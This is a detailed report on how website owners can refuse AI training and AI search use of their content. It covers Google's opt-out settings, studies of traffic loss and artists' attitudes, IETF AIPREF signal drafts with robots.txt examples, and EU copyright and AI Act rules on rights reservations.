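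In June 2026, under pressure from the UK's competition regulator, Google began testing a separate setting in Search Console, its free service for site owners. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) quotes a Google notice that the setting had reached all websites worldwide by August 31. AI Overviews had launched in the United States in May 2024, so site owners waited more than two years for an exit of their own. Google's *Search generative AI control*, the help page for the setting, confirms that it includes every site by default and has no effect on AI training. An owner who wants to leave everything therefore needs more than one control:

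| Google control | What it stops | What the site gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | Gemini training, and use as a source in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI | A place among the sources for those answers |
| Search generative AI control | Use in AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover, Google's news feed | Links and visits from those features |
| `noindex`, a tag on the page | Any appearance in Google Search | All visits from Google Search |

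The new setting usually takes effect within a day or two. It applies to a whole site or to a section that the owner has registered separately. PPC Land reports that control over individual pages is due on March 3, 2027.

Google says that leaving the AI features does not affect a site's ranking in ordinary results. It also says, in its June announcement *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, that sites that leave will get no visits from those features. That loss may be small. Chowdhury cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults, who clicked a source named in the AI summary in only 1% of visits where a summary appeared. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits without a summary.

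Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference. But according to PPC Land, a randomized experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users found that AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%.

A site that opts out can't expect to win back the clicks it loses to Google's summaries, because Google can still make a summary from other sites' pages. Google's help page warns that this content may resemble the excluded site's. The summary would disappear only if enough sites with the same information opted out, which no single owner can bring about. Most sites therefore lose little by opting out, but they also achieve little.

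Site owners lose much more by leaving search altogether, and they seem to avoid it. Two hosting services that Liu and colleagues examined, Adobe Portfolio and Weebly, let customers block search engines but not AI crawlers specifically. None of the artists in the study who used these services had blocked search engines.

### What blocking costs a news site

Blocking only AI crawlers appears to have no downside, since Google and Bing can still index the site. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, tested this on 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC and The New York Times.

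The sites began blocking AI crawlers at different times, mostly in the second half of 2023. Zhao and Berman found the dates in archived robots.txt files and used a method called difference-in-differences. For each group of sites that blocked in the same week, they calculated:

```
effect = (change in visits at sites that blocked)
       − (change in visits at sites that had not yet blocked)
```

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a slow news month. The method assumes that visits to the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Zhao and Berman ended the main comparison in May 2024 because the launch of AI Overviews could also have changed traffic.

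In the six weeks after a site blocked AI crawlers, its weekly visits were about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been. The average site in the sample had 5.65 million visits a day, so 7% is roughly 400,000 visits a day. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, between 6.5% and 7.4%. One of them, Comscore, records the browsing of a panel of American households, so the fall can't be only lost bot traffic. But only the estimate from SimilarWeb, which estimates website visits, was clearly different from zero, and its margin of error ran from a fall of under 1% to a fall of about 14%.

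Zhao and Berman found that visits to the sites that blocked had not already been falling faster than visits to other sites, and that a recent drop did not make a site more likely to block. When they assigned the blocking dates at random, the effect mostly disappeared. Of the 24 sites that blocked AI crawlers, 19 changed nothing else in robots.txt when they did so, and none changed its rules for Googlebot or Bingbot. Even publishers determined to refuse AI kept their place in search, as the FLoC comparison predicted.

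The size and duration of the loss are still uncertain. The first version of the study, from December 2025, estimated a 23% fall in all visits and a 14% fall in visits by people, but the revision cut the estimate for all visits by two-thirds. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Zhao and Berman extended the analysis to the 500 largest news sites and found a fall of about 7% among the top 50, a smaller and uncertain one among the next 50, and none among the other 400.

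The cause is unclear too. Zhao and Berman suggest that AI assistants mention a publisher less often once it blocks their crawlers, so fewer people think of visiting its site. That could explain a slow decline, but six weeks is very short for such an effect. Blocking GPTBot cannot change a model that OpenAI has already trained. Blocking the fetchers that open pages for a waiting user could have a quick effect, but AI assistants sent publishers few visitors before May 2024. Most of the 30 sites eventually blocked the crawlers, leaving few for comparison later.

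A large news site might reasonably expect a modest loss for a few months, but the study gives no good reason to expect one for a small site. The figures come from before AI answers became routine in search, so the loss may be larger now.

Large publishers have a way to make up for what they lose by opting out. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to companies that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith, and some of the deals require ChatGPT to link to the publisher's pages. Blocking GPTBot gave these companies access to sell. Someone with a portfolio of 40 drawings is unlikely to be offered such a deal.

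### What artists know and want

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. Two-thirds considered themselves professionals, and 87% earned money from their art. More than half lived in North America and a quarter in Europe.

About 79% of the artists expected AI-generated art to have at least a moderate effect on their job security, and 83% had already taken steps to protect themselves. Most of those used Glaze, a program that alters an image slightly so that AI models learn less from it. Others posted less work or uploaded it at low resolution.

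Of the artists surveyed, 59% (119) had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 113 of them understood roughly what it does, and 75% said they were likely or very likely to use it. A larger share, 97% of all the artists surveyed, wanted a general tool that would block AI crawlers. Of those who had not heard of robots.txt, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. The same team's crawler test suggests they were too pessimistic about the large training crawlers.

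Of the 38 artists who had their own website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over the file.

Artists in general probably feel less strongly than those in the sample. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and professional groups and asked people to pass the survey on, which tends to attract those who care about the subject. Opting out also takes more effort than answering a survey.

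Liu and colleagues also examined the websites of 1,182 members of two American artists' associations, so they could compare the answers with what artists do. Squarespace customers can refuse AI crawlers by pressing one button, and 49 of the 293 artists on Squarespace (17%) had done so. That is far below the 75% who said they would probably use robots.txt, though the two groups are not the same people. It is also about 90 times the 0.19% that Lawenda found among Squarespace sites in general. Artists evidently care more than other site owners, but most of them still keep the default.

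Squarespace also overstates what its button does. In the button's description, it tells customers "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but pressing the button only adds the names of ten AI crawlers to robots.txt. An artist who presses it may wrongly think that their site won't be scanned for training.

### People without a signal of their own

Many of the artists couldn't have opted out. ArtStation, a portfolio service, hosted about a fifth of the websites in the study. All its customers have the same robots.txt, which doesn't disallow AI crawlers, and they can't edit it. ArtStation's terms say it won't license their work for training generative AI, and it puts automated visitors through a test, but both protections depend on the company. Carbonmade, a smaller service, disallows GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers, and they can't change that either.

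People who post on social media or sell pictures through stock-image services also cannot set the robots.txt rules that cover their work. In an October 2023 mailing-list message, which Quinn (2023) answered, Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe wrote that robots.txt assumes that whoever owns the content also controls the website. A novelist who posts a chapter on Facebook, for example, has no say over Facebook's robots.txt.

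FLoC had the same gap, because ordinary Chrome users and bloggers who couldn't set their site's HTTP headers depended on a browser maker or a host to act for them. Rival browser makers lost little by refusing FLoC. A social network has less reason to refuse AI training on its users' posts, especially if it can sell access to them or train its own models on them.

A platform could instead pass on each user's preference. Bluesky, a social network, proposed letting its users say whether outside companies may use their posts for purposes such as generative AI. According to Hingle and Knodel, some users protested because they thought Bluesky had changed its own position on AI training. The proposal would have given them more control, though crawlers could still have ignored their preferences.

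Copies are even harder to opt out, because an author's robots.txt covers only the author's own site. Quinn, who runs IPTC, a standards body for news media, pointed out that IPTC had just added a field to photo files where the owner can refuse data mining. But X, for example, removes some of the data embedded in images when people upload them.

### Should silence mean yes or no?

These difficulties lead some critics to reject opt-outs altogether. Newton-Rex (2024), in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, argues that AI companies should have to ask permission first. Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive, has published music and writing on more than a dozen platforms, some now half forgotten, and says opting all of it out may be impossible.

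The argument rests mainly on a gap between what people want and what they do. In a survey of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said AI companies must ask permission before using their work. But when the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal, only 10% did. Newton-Rex concludes that people don't know they can opt out, and gives the example of teachers on the course platform Udemy who heard about an opt-out period after it had closed.

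Some of AudioSparx's members may have been happy with the deal, so the 10% doesn't prove ignorance. The artist survey is better evidence because it measured awareness directly, and it supports Newton-Rex's complaint that opt-outs favor the large and well informed. Cloudflare figures in the essay show the same pattern. In 2024, 40% of the ten most visited sites blocked AI bots, compared with 3% of the top million.

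Newton-Rex also raises a problem that would remain even if every AI company obeyed robots.txt. AI companies train new models partly on text that older models wrote. If an older model learned from a novelist's work before the novelist opted out, its output can carry some of what it learned into the next model. To prevent this, the company would have to recreate that text without the old model, and Newton-Rex knows of no company that has done so because of an opt-out.

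Even in 2024, a site that used Google-Extended to opt out of training kept its place in Search. Newton-Rex's claim that owners who opt out of training also "opt out of being findable on the internet" was therefore too strong.

The strongest reply to Newton-Rex is that an opt-in rule would limit who could build AI models and study the web. Most site owners keep the default, so the rule would exclude nearly every site, including those whose owners don't mind AI training. Liu and colleagues found that only 79 of 40,455 sites, about 0.2%, explicitly allowed GPTBot. More would allow it if permission were required, since a shop that wants chatbots to recommend it would have a reason to agree. But permission would probably come slowly, site by site.

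Large companies could cope with an opt-in rule because they can pay publishers for licenses and already hold years of old copies, which the rule might not reach. Universities and small companies often rely on Common Crawl. The New York Times and several Danish media companies have asked Common Crawl to remove their pages from its past archives, and Hingle and Knodel report that its director, Rich Skrenta, considers such removals a threat to the open web. An opt-in rule would have the same effect on almost every site at once. Lawmakers could exempt research, but Common Crawl lets anyone download its archive, so it would have to start checking who its users are.

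Developers lose much less by honoring opt-outs. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly published model whose developers removed text they had collected from sites that later blocked AI crawlers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* found that removing opted-out sites had little effect on model performance. The researchers had the resources to test only fairly small models, and they warn that the effect may grow as more sites opt out. Both projects removed a small part of the available text, so they don't show how well a model would perform if trained only on sites that had given permission.

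The reply is convincing for the web as a whole, but much less so for creative work. Few of the startups that Mehri and colleagues checked blocked training crawlers, and a software company that doesn't block them probably has no objection to training. Illustrators who don't block them often do object. A hosting company usually knows which kind of customer it has, so a portfolio service could refuse training by default and let artists change the setting, while a shop platform could ask each merchant at sign-up. That would leave most of the web open to researchers and small developers without assuming that artists who have never heard of robots.txt consent to training.

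## Attempts to agree on one signal for AI use

A portfolio service that decides to refuse AI training for its artists has no single signal that every AI company reads. FLoC didn't have this problem because only Chrome used cohorts. Google could choose the name `interest-cohort`, add it to a header that browsers already supported, and begin the trial four weeks after announcing it to developers.

Publishers, engineers and AI companies have been negotiating a signal for AI use since early 2025 in an IETF working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF. The group missed its August 2026 target. In October, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed Kevin Kelley's shared signal, which the group had not yet considered.

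### Two drafts, one for words and one for delivery

AIPREF grew out of the September 2024 workshop on AI opt-outs. The Internet Architecture Board published the workshop's report in May 2026 as RFC 9969. Nottingham and Krishnan, who now chair AIPREF, write that participants blamed much of the trouble with opt-outs on a lack of coordination and standards, and that one said "robots.txt is broken and we broke it".

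Under its charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, the working group is to develop a shared vocabulary, a way to attach it to web content and a method for reconciling conflicting statements. The charter excludes enforcement, audits and ways of verifying who runs a crawler, which the workshop also set aside, at least at first. Even a finished standard would therefore leave site owners relying on AI companies' word.

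The vocabulary draft has two editors, Paul Keller of Open Future, a digital-policy organisation, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define two uses in the version of August 19:

- `train-ai` means using a page to adjust the learned parameters of an AI model that produces synthetic content, such as text or images.
- `search` means using a page in an application that mainly selects pages and sends users to them. Each result has to link to the original, and excerpts have to help users judge its relevance. Summaries don't count as search.

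A site can answer `y` or `n` to each. The second draft, by Illyes and Thomson, attaches the answers to pages through a line called `Content-Usage`. If the owner of example.com wants the recipes in search results but not in AI models, the server can send this header with each page:

```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

The owner can also cover the whole site in robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
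Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

`Allow: /` lets every crawler fetch the recipes, and the last line is a use signal. A search company that honors the signal can index a recipe, show its title and an excerpt, and train a ranking model on it if that model is used only for search. The company cannot train a chatbot on the recipe.

Under Keller and Thomson's AIPREF draft, the preference is "unknown" if the owner states nothing. How to treat an unknown preference is left to each company and the law, so a developer that treats it as permission is following the draft. In the FLoC trial, Google made that decision itself and included sites with ads unless they opted out.

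Small mistakes also produce "unknown", because the draft instructs programs to ignore answers they don't recognize. They are easy to make, since Cloudflare's Content Signals uses `ai-train=no` where the IETF draft has `train-ai=n`:

| What the owner writes after `Content-Usage:` | Resulting preference on training |
|---|---|
| `train-ai=n` | Refused |
| `train-ai=no` | Unknown |
| `ai-train=n` | Unknown |
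| `Train-AI=n` | Unknown, and any other answers in the line are lost too |

When two valid statements conflict, the refusal takes precedence. If example.com's robots.txt allows training but the page for one soup has a header with `train-ai=n`, a company should leave that page out and may train on the rest. A contract between the owner and the company can override both statements. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), participants disagreed about whether a site's own terms of service should also take precedence, and the draft does not settle the question.

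### The words nobody could settle

The chairs of an IETF group judge whether a draft has "rough consensus" instead of holding a majority vote, and they issue a last call for objections before sending it on for publication. AIPREF planned to submit its drafts in August 2025. That July, its vocabulary had a broad category for all automated processing, with narrower ones inside it for AI training, generative AI training, AI use and search.

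AI use was the hardest term to define. It meant giving a page to a trained model, as when ChatGPT opens a recipe to answer a question. Publishers wanted to control this use because they expected it to be central to new business models. Opponents replied that the category would cover almost anything people do with a web page once AI is part of ordinary software. They also feared that lawmakers would turn a voluntary preference into an obligation. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) called the two positions irreconcilable. On August 8, the working group's chairs told the editors to remove the term. Open Future thought this made sense for the time being, but warned that a vocabulary without it risked missing one of its main purposes.

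The last call failed even with the term removed from the draft, and on September 23, 2025 the IETF moved the deadline back a year. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), a machine-written summary of the group's November meeting, described the group as "back to square one".

Search was almost as difficult. Publishers wanted to refuse AI but stay in ordinary search results. At a meeting in Zürich that autumn, search companies explained that ordinary search also involves training AI models on indexed pages, so they could not honor a request to allow search but refuse all training. Participants could not agree to call the category "search" and used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder, according to Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2025).

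The Zürich proposal defined uses by what the user sees. "AI output" would cover anything an AI system generated from a page, while "search" would cover only links and word-for-word excerpts. Each category included any training it needed. By November the "AI output" category had run into difficulty, partly because nobody could tell how far a preference still applied to a text once one AI agent had passed it to another company's system. The "search" category survived, which explains the unusual permission to train a ranking model.

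The group also argued over a catch-all covering every kind of automated processing. Supporters wanted a way to refuse uses that nobody had thought of yet. Opponents said site owners could unintentionally refuse screen readers, automatic captions and research tools. Supporters answered that companies could ignore a preference for a good reason, but this is little reassurance for someone who depends on a screen reader made by a cautious company. The draft once listed acceptable reasons, but the August 2026 version does not. The chairs decided in November 2025 that the catch-all would probably have to go, and it is not in the current draft.

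The group had trouble defining even "AI training," because a spam filter is also a trained model. In Toronto in April 2026, it compared a definition limited to models with generative abilities or purposes to one that covered AI models generally. Some participants worried that the narrow definition would let a company train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate text. In a poll, the room favored the broad definition. The August draft returned to generative models but defines them by how the company uses the model, which seems to address that concern without covering every spam filter.

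In another Toronto poll, participants voted 75% to 25% to drop the requirement that search excerpts be "verbatim", so that a search engine could translate an excerpt or read it aloud. Publishers also asked again for a say over AI answers, now called "AI input". They argued that AI systems were replacing visits from search, and complained of "Frankenstein recipes" that could damage a site's reputation. They had a good case, since the two current categories give a recipe site no way to refuse this use.

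### A missed target

By March 2026 the chairs were aiming for a "minimum viable product", according to that month's meeting minutes (IETF, 2026). This fits the workshop's view that a complex vocabulary was unlikely to succeed. It also fits a warning from a participant at the November meeting, who recalled an earlier IETF group on location privacy whose very specific preferences never came into wide use.

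In July 2026 the IETF still listed the attachment draft as expired, because its editors had not updated it since October 28, 2025, and IETF drafts expire after six months without an update. Expiry doesn't cancel the work, and the draft remained one of the group's two official documents. The vocabulary draft was current, but its April and August versions both opened with a notice that the contents did not reflect the group's consensus.

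The group met again at the end of August and revised both definitions. The most recent account is *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (November 4, 2026) by Alissa Cooper, who helped organize the 2024 workshop and directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy center. She reported progress on "AI training", a mostly agreed definition of "search", and continuing disagreement over AI answers. A Japanese guide to the latest draft, AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), lists AI answers alongside training and search, so the editors may have added a third category since August. If they did, Cooper's account suggests that it is still only a proposal.

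### What sites use in the meantime

Other groups have published signals of their own, and some of these can express choices that the IETF vocabulary cannot.

| Signal | Who created it | Where a site puts it | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDMRep | A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body | HTTP header, tag in the page, or a file on the site | That the owner reserves text and data mining rights, with a link to terms |
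| ai.txt | Spawning, a start-up that builds opt-out tools for artists | A file on the site | Which kinds of file, such as images or audio, developers may train on |
| Content Signals | Cloudflare | robots.txt | Separate answers for search, AI input and AI training |
| Really Simple Licensing | A group of publishers and technology companies | A license file that robots.txt links to | Permitted uses and the payment or credit the owner wants for them |

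TDMRep's basic header, `tdm-reservation: 1`, doesn't distinguish training a chatbot from any other text mining, because its creators wrote it to fit an opt-out in EU copyright law. Spawning designed ai.txt for developers to check when they download files, because some train on lists of image links and download the images long after the lists were made. Really Simple Licensing suits publishers who would accept training at a price, a condition that none of the IETF's answers can express.

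Content Signals is clearly in use, since platforms such as Shoptet write it for their customers. Tags and files outside robots.txt were much rarer in Lawenda's crawl. Participants at the 2024 workshop had also noted that no alternative to robots.txt had received as much attention from AI companies or site owners. This is a serious weakness for TDMRep and ai.txt, however well they suit their purposes, because a refusal has no effect on a developer whose software doesn't look for it.

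### A signal from the companies that will read it

Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, took a shorter route, an ordinary robots.txt group named after a use instead of a crawler. An owner who wanted to keep everything except the soups out of training would write:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /soups/
```

Anyone can submit a draft like this to the IETF, which receives more than 1,000 a year. The draft has no formal standing. But Cooper expects that it may become the usual way to refuse training whatever the IETF decides, because the companies behind it have all committed to support it by 2027.

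FLoC's header came about in a similar way. In both cases, the companies that would have to obey the signal chose its form and fitted it into a format that servers already used, so nobody had to persuade those companies to read it. Kelley's draft is less one-sided, though, because it takes its definition of training from the vocabulary that came out of the AIPREF group's long argument. The group had not agreed on the signal's form.

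The companies also decided what to leave out. Cooper points out that Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, backed a signal that doesn't let sites allow search and refuse training in one place. The signal has no entry for AI answers either. Publishers had spent more than a year asking for both features. Site owners who objected to FLoC likewise had only the header that Google offered.

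The shared AI signal will work differently at each company, whereas FLoC's header had a single meaning. Sasson reports that Google will treat the signal as a block on Google-Extended unless the site has a separate rule for that name, so refusing training will also remove the site's pages from the sources for Gemini's answers. Microsoft will apply it to training alone and offer a separate setting for AI answers, which allows them by default. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes a signal about "foundational generative AI training" and commits OpenAI to keeping its existing crawler controls. OpenAI has not explained which rule it will follow if a site allows GPTBot but refuses training through the shared signal.

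### Does it help to send several signals?

Site owners benefit from having several places to put a signal because robots.txt does not travel with copies of their content. Participants at the 2024 workshop also concluded that owners need more than one. If every place used the same words, the extra signals would be fairly safe, because under the IETF rule a refusal wins when signals conflict. An old plugin could leave behind a refusal that excludes a shop that wants to be in AI models, but the shop could delete it.

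Having several vocabularies is harmful because an owner can refuse in one without knowing that a company reads another. Sasson explains that rules for `*` do not count toward Kelley's signal, and a robots.txt file without the new group expresses no preference. No file on the web had that group when Kelley published the draft. The thousands of Shoptet shops with a Content Signals line refusing training have therefore not refused in the form that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to read.

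Changing from one signal to another can also undo a refusal. Microsoft has let sites use two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to limit its AI use of their pages, but it will stop treating them as AI opt-outs on March 1, 2027. Once it finds one of its new preferences anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on all the site's pages. A newspaper that updated its news pages first and its archive a month later would leave the archive unprotected for that month.

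For now, owners are safest if they keep the rules for individual crawlers and add the new group, as Sasson recommends. The extra lines are free, but someone has to know that they exist. Shoptet could add them to all its shops in one software release, as it apparently did with Content Signals. An artist who pressed Squarespace's button has a list of ten crawler names, and will get the new signal only if Squarespace adds it or the artist finds another way to publish it.

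## What law and regulators changed

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to support the new training signal, and each could stop. A law can make such a commitment binding, and European Union law now does so for AI training, to some extent. European law also affected FLoC, but much earlier, by deterring Google from running the trial there.

### Why FLoC never reached Europe

Although European regulators are commonly said to have banned FLoC, none is known to have done so in the United Kingdom or the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Google itself left these countries out of the trial. Kleber told a web-standards group on March 23, 2021 that Google would not turn on the trial for users in the EEA. According to AdExchanger's *Google Will Not Run FLoC Origin Tests In Europe*, Google was unsure which company would be the "data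 controller" and which the "data processor" when Chrome created cohorts.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data and carries most of the legal duties, while a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. FLoC didn't fit these roles well. Chrome used Google's method to calculate a cohort on the user's device from visits to other people's websites, and advertising companies then read the result. It was unclear whether Google, the websites or the advertising companies had to ask the user's permission, or who would be liable if nobody asked.

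Google never presented the exclusion as permanent. Hours after the meeting, Vale wrote on Twitter that Google was working to start testing in Europe as soon as possible. Search Engine Land's *Google's current FLoC tests aren't GDPR compliant* reported a similar plan for the UK, which Kleber's remark had not covered. Google dropped FLoC before testing it in either place.

Consent was the harder problem. The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires companies to get a person's consent before reading information stored on their device, and Chrome worked out cohorts from the browsing history stored there. Digiday's *So FLoC trials are delayed in Europe thanks to GDPR. Now what?* pointed out that Chrome did not ask for consent when it assigned a cohort. Asking would have made FLoC opt-in for European users, and Brave thought an opt-in system could never reach the scale advertisers need.

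Regulators raised the same concern. Schoon, in *Now EU regulators are worried about Google's FLoC initiative, too*, relayed statements that WIRED had collected. Johannes Caspar, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, objected mainly that Chrome had FLoC on by default, because placing people in cohorts could count as processing personal data and so require their freely given consent. The French authority, CNIL, said it was "particularly attentive", the Belgian authority was also watching, and the Irish authority was "consulting" with Google. None had announced a formal investigation.

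Schoon also mentioned an investigation that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had opened in January 2021 into how the whole Privacy Sandbox would affect competition in advertising. The CMA worried that Google's rivals would lose the data they got from third-party cookies, while Google kept plenty of its own. Privacy regulators feared that FLoC would reveal too much about people, so a change that satisfied them could easily have made the CMA's concern worse, and vice versa.

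Only the CMA's inquiry produced a binding result. In February 2022 it accepted commitments from Google, including a promise not to remove third-party cookies until the CMA's competition concerns were resolved. By then Google had replaced FLoC with Topics, so the commitments limited its plans for cookies but did not address the 2021 trial.

Google's caution protected people in Europe but not European websites, because Google chose who was in the trial by the user's location. If someone in Canada read a German newspaper that carried ads, the visit could count toward the reader's cohort, and the newspaper had to send the header to prevent it.

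### In European copyright law, silence means yes

The main European rules on AI training come from copyright law, and their default is the opposite of the one that stopped FLoC. Training a model involves copying works, which normally requires the rightholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, defined as any automated technique for analyzing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Anyone with lawful access to a work, including a company, may copy it for this purpose.

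Under Article 4(3) of the directive, the exception does not apply where rightholders have "expressly reserved" this use in a suitable way, such as by machine-readable means for works published online. This rights reservation is the legal form of the AI opt-out. Article 3 has a separate exception for research organizations, with no opt-out.

The privacy rules that worried Google did not treat a user's silence as consent, whereas the exception in Article 4 applies unless a website owner opts out. Default-on training in the EU is therefore a choice legislators made years before ChatGPT, as well as a habit of AI companies. Many rightholders dislike it, and some argue that the mining exceptions were never meant for copying on this scale, as MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports.

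EU countries wrote the opt-out into their own laws in different words. Lawenda compared five of them:

| Country | Condition for reserving works published online |
|---|---|
| Germany | Effective only in machine-readable form |
| Poland | Machine-readable format, with metadata |
| Czech Republic | Express and appropriate, by machine-readable means |
| Hungary | Advance objection in machine-readable form |
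| Slovakia | Express, with no required form |

The same line in robots.txt could therefore be a valid opt-out in Germany and a doubtful one in Poland, where it is unclear what metadata a robots.txt file could supply. In Slovakia, an opt-out written as an ordinary sentence might be enough, although Slovak courts have to interpret their law in line with the directive. These differences have had little visible effect so far, since platforms accounted for most of the gaps between countries that Lawenda measured.

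Article 4 also does little about late objections. Companies may keep copies made under the exception for as long as the mining requires. If a company copied a recipe in 2022 and the owner objected in 2024, the company can argue that it made the copy lawfully and may still keep it. The owner can answer that each new training run makes new copies, which the objection covers.

### Does robots.txt count as a reservation?

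National courts have begun to answer this, though in cases about other kinds of copying. Lawenda cites a December 2024 judgment in which Budapest's appeal court accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection, in a dispute over a search engine that had indexed a website. About five weeks earlier, in a case against a news monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam had found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.

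The Amsterdam ruling should worry website owners who name only one or two crawlers, because a rule for GPTBot may reserve rights against OpenAI and nobody else. A signal that names a use, such as Kelley's `__usage_ai-training` or Cloudflare's `ai-train=no`, avoids this problem because it applies no matter who is crawling.

The most authoritative view so far came on November 3, 2026, in *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, sued over Google's use of its articles in Gemini. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the judges on how to decide. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have started their deliberations, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

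Szpunar considered the training questions hypothetical, since there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, but he answered them for completeness. The mining exception generally covers training a language model. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten* that a developer must have lawful access, which rules out pirate libraries and getting around technical protection, and must respect opt-outs. Szpunar described robots.txt as a common way to opt out and also accepted Google-Extended. Even a reservation in a site's terms of service could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

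If the judges agree, a robots.txt rule would have legal weight across the EU that RFC 9309 does not give it. The acceptance of Google-Extended matters too, because it signals how content may be used and does not stop any crawler from fetching it. But Szpunar warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional, and the judges can decide the case without discussing training.

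### The photographer and the image dataset

German courts have dealt with a reservation in more detail. LAION, a non-profit association, built a public dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions for training AI models. To build it, LAION copied a picture by stock photographer Robert Kneschke from the website of an image agency whose terms forbade automated copying. Kneschke sued and lost in Hamburg's regional court in September 2024, then lost again on appeal on December 10, 2025.

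The appeal court held that LAION could rely on the research exception, which no opt-out can override, as Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* explains. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* adds that the court also applied the general mining exception, where an opt-out does count. The agency's opt-out failed because it was not machine-readable, as Preiss (2025) reported in *Laion AI image scraping row escalates*. The court judged this by the technology of 2021, when LAION made the copy, so the same wording might pass today because language models can now read terms of service.

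In 2024 the lower court suggested that ordinary prose might count as machine-readable. According to Lawenda, the appeal court called the question disputed and described the requirement as open to any technology. It did not choose among the forms under discussion, which included robots.txt and TDMRep.

Under the research exception, a research body may also lawfully compile a list of image links like LAION's, even if the images' owners have opted out. A company that downloads the images makes its own copies, so it has to check for opt-outs itself.

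Kneschke appealed again, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a hearing on September 3, 2026, the date CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) had given. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives December 17 as the expected decision date.

### Whose reservation is a platform's default?

The Hamburg appeal court also ruled that an agency could reserve rights for its photographers. It attributed the agency's reservation to Kneschke because the agency held a license under its contract with him. The ruling is useful to people who publish through intermediaries, such as illustrators on a portfolio service whose terms give it a license to their work.

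A shop platform that writes a line into robots.txt is in a weaker position because it may hold no license to a merchant's product photos beyond what it needs to display them, and the merchant may never have seen the setting. Article 4(3) requires rightholders to have reserved their rights "expressly", and it is hard to argue that a merchant did so when the platform selected the option. Lawenda considers the question legally open, and the answer would determine the status of between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs in the five countries measured.

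The arguments for accepting defaults are mostly practical. The merchant agreed to the platform's terms, can change the setting, and keeps control of the result. The text a crawler reads also doesn't show who chose it, so a rule that depended on the merchant's state of mind would be very hard to apply. A developer could reply that Lawenda identified the templates without much trouble, and that an AI company could do the same and ignore every matching file. A court that allowed this would invalidate most Czech opt-outs.

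The easiest fix is for platforms to add a contract clause saying they reserve mining rights on the merchant's behalf unless told otherwise. Their position would then be closer to that of the agency in Hamburg.

### The AI Act and the list that isn't there

Rightholders must sue to enforce copyright, which few artists can afford, but the EU's AI Act adds a duty that a public authority enforces. Article 53(1)(c) requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting rights reservations. The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act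 Article 53*, negotiators who reopened parts of the Act in May 2026 did not change that date.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out what the duty involves. According to Project DisCo, a site run by a technology industry association, the main commitment for companies that sign is to read and follow instructions in robots.txt and in other machine-readable protocols that standards bodies have adopted, or that are widely used and "generally agreed" in EU-level discussions. Lawenda notes that signing doesn't prove that a company complies with copyright law. Reservations made in other suitable ways remain valid.

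Refusing to sign doesn't prove the reverse. Meta declined, yet its training crawler obeyed robots.txt in the test by Liu and colleagues.

The robots.txt part of the commitment covers only the RFC 9309 format, which lets a crawler skip any line it doesn't recognize. A signatory that skips `Content-Signal: ai-train=no` has therefore arguably complied with that part. Whether it must respect the line depends on the other part of the commitment, and so on which protocols count as generally agreed.

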